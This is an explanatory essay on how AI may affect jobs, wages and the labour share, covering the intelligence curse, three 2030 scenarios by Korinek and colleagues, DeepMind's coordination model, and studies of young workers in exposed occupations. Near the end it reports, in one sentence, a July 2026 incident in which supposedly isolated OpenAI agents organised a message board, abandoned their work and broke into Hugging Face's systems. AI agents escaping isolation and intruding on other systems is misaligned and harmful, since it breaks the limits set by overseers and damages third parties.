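In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. Suppose educating a child costs a government $200,000 and adds $300,000 to the taxes that child will pay as an adult. A ruler who cares only about revenue will fund schools. If automation halves the extra tax to $150,000, the government loses $50,000 on each child, and the ruler would rather spend the money on data centres.

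Norway is the usual counterexample: it became rich from oil and still spends generously on its people. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Elected governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who pay little tax on wages but vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the right to vote is itself less secure when a state no longer needs its citizens' work or military service. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive and harder to replace, and they want stronger democratic institutions before the change is complete.

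People can bargain for legal protection most effectively while employers and governments still need them. A constitutional right to an income or a piece of land might outlast the conditions that produced it. But judges, police officers and soldiers enforce constitutions, and machines could replace those people too.

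## What do labour data and near-term forecasts show?

The clearest sign of displacement in American data so far is a relative fall in the employment of people in their early twenties in jobs that AI can do. Economists disagree about whether AI caused it. In autumn 2026, economists at two AI companies published models of what could happen to jobs and pay.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a task model to the United States up to the start of 2030. The model divides workers into those whose tasks AI can speed up or take over and those whose work it cannot do. The first group holds cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and makes up 62% of workers. The second includes builders, cleaners and drivers. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs mostly have to look for work in the second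 group, which takes time and raises unemployment.

The first five rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results. The model compares GDP, wages and labour income with a scenario without AI in which GDP grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
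| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
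| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and does 40% of those, or 12% of all tasks. It cuts the cost of each task it does by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Because labour initially receives 60% of income, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2%. GDP rises by more because firms also invest in 14% more capital.

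Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario because workers get a smaller share of a larger economy. They receive 45.2% of an output 1.324 times the baseline, which is almost exactly 60% of baseline output. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31% of their pay, other workers gain nearly the same amount of money, and capital owners' income rises by 81%.

Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the model because it treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When AI makes designs and permits cheap, for example, builders become the bottleneck. This result depends heavily on leaving out capable robots, which could also do the builders' work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason. They also leave out recessions, the effect of layoffs on consumer spending, and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

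Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, published the scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them. The plain-language version, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. Several reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all.

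The scenarios cover most of the range of published forecasts. The modest scenario is slightly above Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate. The substantial scenario matches 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies, such as Briggs and Kodnani's estimate of about 1.5 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth. The extreme scenario resembles models of AGI such as Korinek and Suh's.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, and the middle half ranged from 3% to 19%. Because this is a survey of the public, it is better evidence about expectations than about the economy.

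### Lower pay or fewer jobs?

Two assumptions shared by all three scenarios strongly affect wages. One is how readily savers supply capital, the question Ben Moll raised about Herbert Simon's optimistic result. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end 9% below the path without AI, instead of 10% above it. If savers supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage would end 30% above that path.

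The other assumption is how quickly pay adjusts, which can affect whether the same technology shows up in the data mainly as lower pay or as lost jobs. In the extreme scenario, half the gap between cognitive wages and the level that would clear the market closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay would end 42% below the path without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, their pay would end 3% above that path and 24% of them would be unemployed.

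Google DeepMind's economists expect pay to change first. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that AI will transform the economy only when AI systems become good at working together, which tests of a single system do not measure. Their model, in *Organizing Intelligence*, separates skill at tasks (competence) from the ability to work with others (coordination).

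In the model, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. Every firm needs both skills, and its competence is their harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills would be more competent than any individual but less competent than the team.

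Coordination limits how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. If c is the average coordination score, the most productive size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

People in the example have a c of about 0.75, which makes the best firm size six. The best size rises to about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Once c passes 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and one giant AI firm takes over any market with enough demand.

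AI crosses the competence threshold when it beats every person at every task. If its coordination has not improved by then, people who coordinate earn more than specialists because they make increasingly capable copies of the AI more productive. Coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39, where running one copy costs 1. If AI crosses the coordination threshold instead, specialists keep jobs in a smaller market, while some human coordinators lose theirs. Specialists still have work in the smaller market just after AI crosses both thresholds, but the paper does not model further improvements in AI.

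Imas concludes that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". In the model, AI of roughly average human ability lowers everyone's pay, but nobody loses their job. This result depends on the lowest pay workers will accept, which the model sets at a quarter of the cost of running an AI copy. When the paper raises that minimum to the full cost of a copy, firms cut jobs instead. Real workers have unemployment benefits, savings and other possible employers, and firms rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so employment could well fall before wages do.

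### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to follow individual workers month by month up to September 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjustment for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations was stable. The fall was concentrated where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and it remained when technology firms were excluded.

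The adjustment came mainly through employment rather than pay, the opposite of what Imas expects. But if firms stop hiring their least experienced applicants, average pay can hold up even while each new recruit gets a worse offer.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They used employers' records from 21 states to compare employment at the end of 2025 with its level in the year to September 2022. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages. The figure for older workers in other industries is calculated from the other figures.

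| Age | Industries most exposed to AI | Other industries | Exposed relative to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% | −20% |
| 35–44 | +2% | +7% | −5% |

Employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% more for young workers than for older ones. In a separate household survey, the Current Population Survey, the difference is 12% for the period up to September 2026. But when Meng and Chen give equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month, the survey estimate shrinks to 2% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

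Meng and Chen then applied the same method to two earlier periods and found relative falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, neither of which generative AI can have caused. Young workers in these industries seem to suffer whenever firms become cautious about hiring, and Meng and Chen could not rule out that higher interest rates contributed this time. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, whereas recently their employment has held steady or grown. That fits the idea that AI does beginners' work, but it is weak evidence because the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

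Studies of firms that adopted AI should be more informative, but they also conflict. Meng and Chen cite one that found adopting firms slowed junior hiring, another that found no such effect in Denmark, and a third that found firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader measure also shows no significant increase in 2026.

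Both kinds of result can be true at once. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer manages a shop instead, employment in programming falls but unemployment stays the same. The graduate may still earn less and miss the training that a programming job would have provided.

### Layoffs, hiring and the labour share

In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

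Companies attribute far fewer job losses to AI than workers do. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that firms attributed to AI. If 3% of the roughly 160 million American workers had lost a job to AI, the total would be nearly 5 million, more than twenty times as many. Workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and firms may replace people without announcing it. Neither figure includes jobs that firms decided not to advertise, and young people would be most likely to lose out in this way.

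American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported that the labour share had dropped to a record low of 53% in the second quarter. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times. These shares differ from each other, and from the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model, because the measures cover different parts of the economy and treat self-employed people's income differently. Changes within one measure can be compared, but the gap between 53% and 60% should not be attributed to AI.

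In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about four percentage points by 2030, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 15 points.

### Why the data fit every model

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or about 1.4% of all tasks. Given the gain per task in their "substantial" scenario, this use would have raised productivity by around 0.3% in total since 2024, which is too little to see in national statistics. Their three scenarios share this starting point and differ little until after 2027.

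The long-run models also allow for an early stage in which wages rise. In the task model's worked example, wages rose until machines did 55% of tasks. In Hanson's model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, and Barnett thinks wages might rise for years. A healthy labour market in 2026 is therefore compatible with all of these models.

The studies of young workers also cannot detect effects that AI had on everyone, even with larger samples, because they measure changes relative to older workers and people in other jobs. If AI had raised or lowered all pay by 5%, these comparisons would not show it. This matters because the long-run models disagree mainly about the general level of wages.

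### Estimates from before AGI

Economists' many estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour vary. Oberfield and Raval (2021) put it between 0.5 and 0.7 for American manufacturing, which makes the two gross complements. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated about 1.25 from differences between countries. For the elasticity between tasks, Korinek and colleagues take 0.5 from research that ultimately rests on a comparison of three broad groups of occupations, but note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

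The choice greatly affects labour's share. The table shows the results of their formula for the extreme scenario, assuming the return on capital does not change.

| Elasticity between tasks | Labour share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 24% |

Labour keeps more when the elasticity is low because spending shifts towards the work that people still do.

None of these estimates measures how easily AGI would replace people. An elasticity between accountants and builders describes how a firm's need for one depends on the price of the other, not whether the firm would accept an AI accountant in place of a human one. Korinek and colleagues assume that an AI contract review is no closer a substitute for a human review than it is for any other task. If clients saw the two reviews as nearly identical, cheap AI reviews would push down the pay of lawyers who still do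 reviews themselves.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour have a similar problem, because they were made when machines could do only some of the work. In the task model, a worker and a machine become perfect substitutes at the margin once machines can do enough of the tasks, even though the elasticity between tasks stays at 0.5. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* calls the elasticity at which AI would start to lower wages "empirically implausible". That judgement is reasonable for the technology of the past few decades, but it assumes that AGI would be no better at replacing people than earlier machines were.

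### What to measure next

The most useful near-term data would link each employer's use of AI to its later staffing decisions. Such data would show whether firms that adopt AI advertise fewer junior posts, leave vacancies unfilled or dismiss people, which Meng and Chen could not distinguish. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that Brynjolfsson and Nela Richardson of ADP are building a live dashboard of entry-level work. The dashboard should reveal changes sooner than annual studies do, but explaining those changes would require data on which firms use AI.

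Researchers could also follow pay in occupations where AI can do the whole job. Suppose a translator charges $30 for an hour's work and an AI can do the same work equally well for $5. If translators' pay falls towards $5 and keeps falling as the AI gets cheaper, the cost of compute is limiting wages, as Restrepo predicts. If translators still earn $30 an hour after several years, customers must value something the AI does not provide.

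As AI takes over office work, a shortage of electricians and builders should raise their wages. If those wages later fall as capable robots get cheaper, the economy may be approaching the point where labour is no longer scarce. The number of new tasks for people also matters. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half the pace of automation over the following thirty years. A ratio of new tasks to automated ones near zero would be a sign of the extreme scenario.

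Imas and colleagues' model requires a measure of how output per AI agent changes as the number of agents grows. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. It also cites a September 2026 estimate by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Its other example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up their own message board and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper treats this as a failure because the agents abandoned their assigned work, but the incident also shows that large numbers of agents can already organise themselves.

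Data on compute earnings and resource rents would help to distinguish between the long-run models. If earnings per unit of compute kept falling after machines could do all essential work, that would favour Hanson's model over Restrepo's. If rents on land and other natural resources took a rising share of income as the machine population grew, that would support Barnett's argument that scarcity will put downward pressure on wages.
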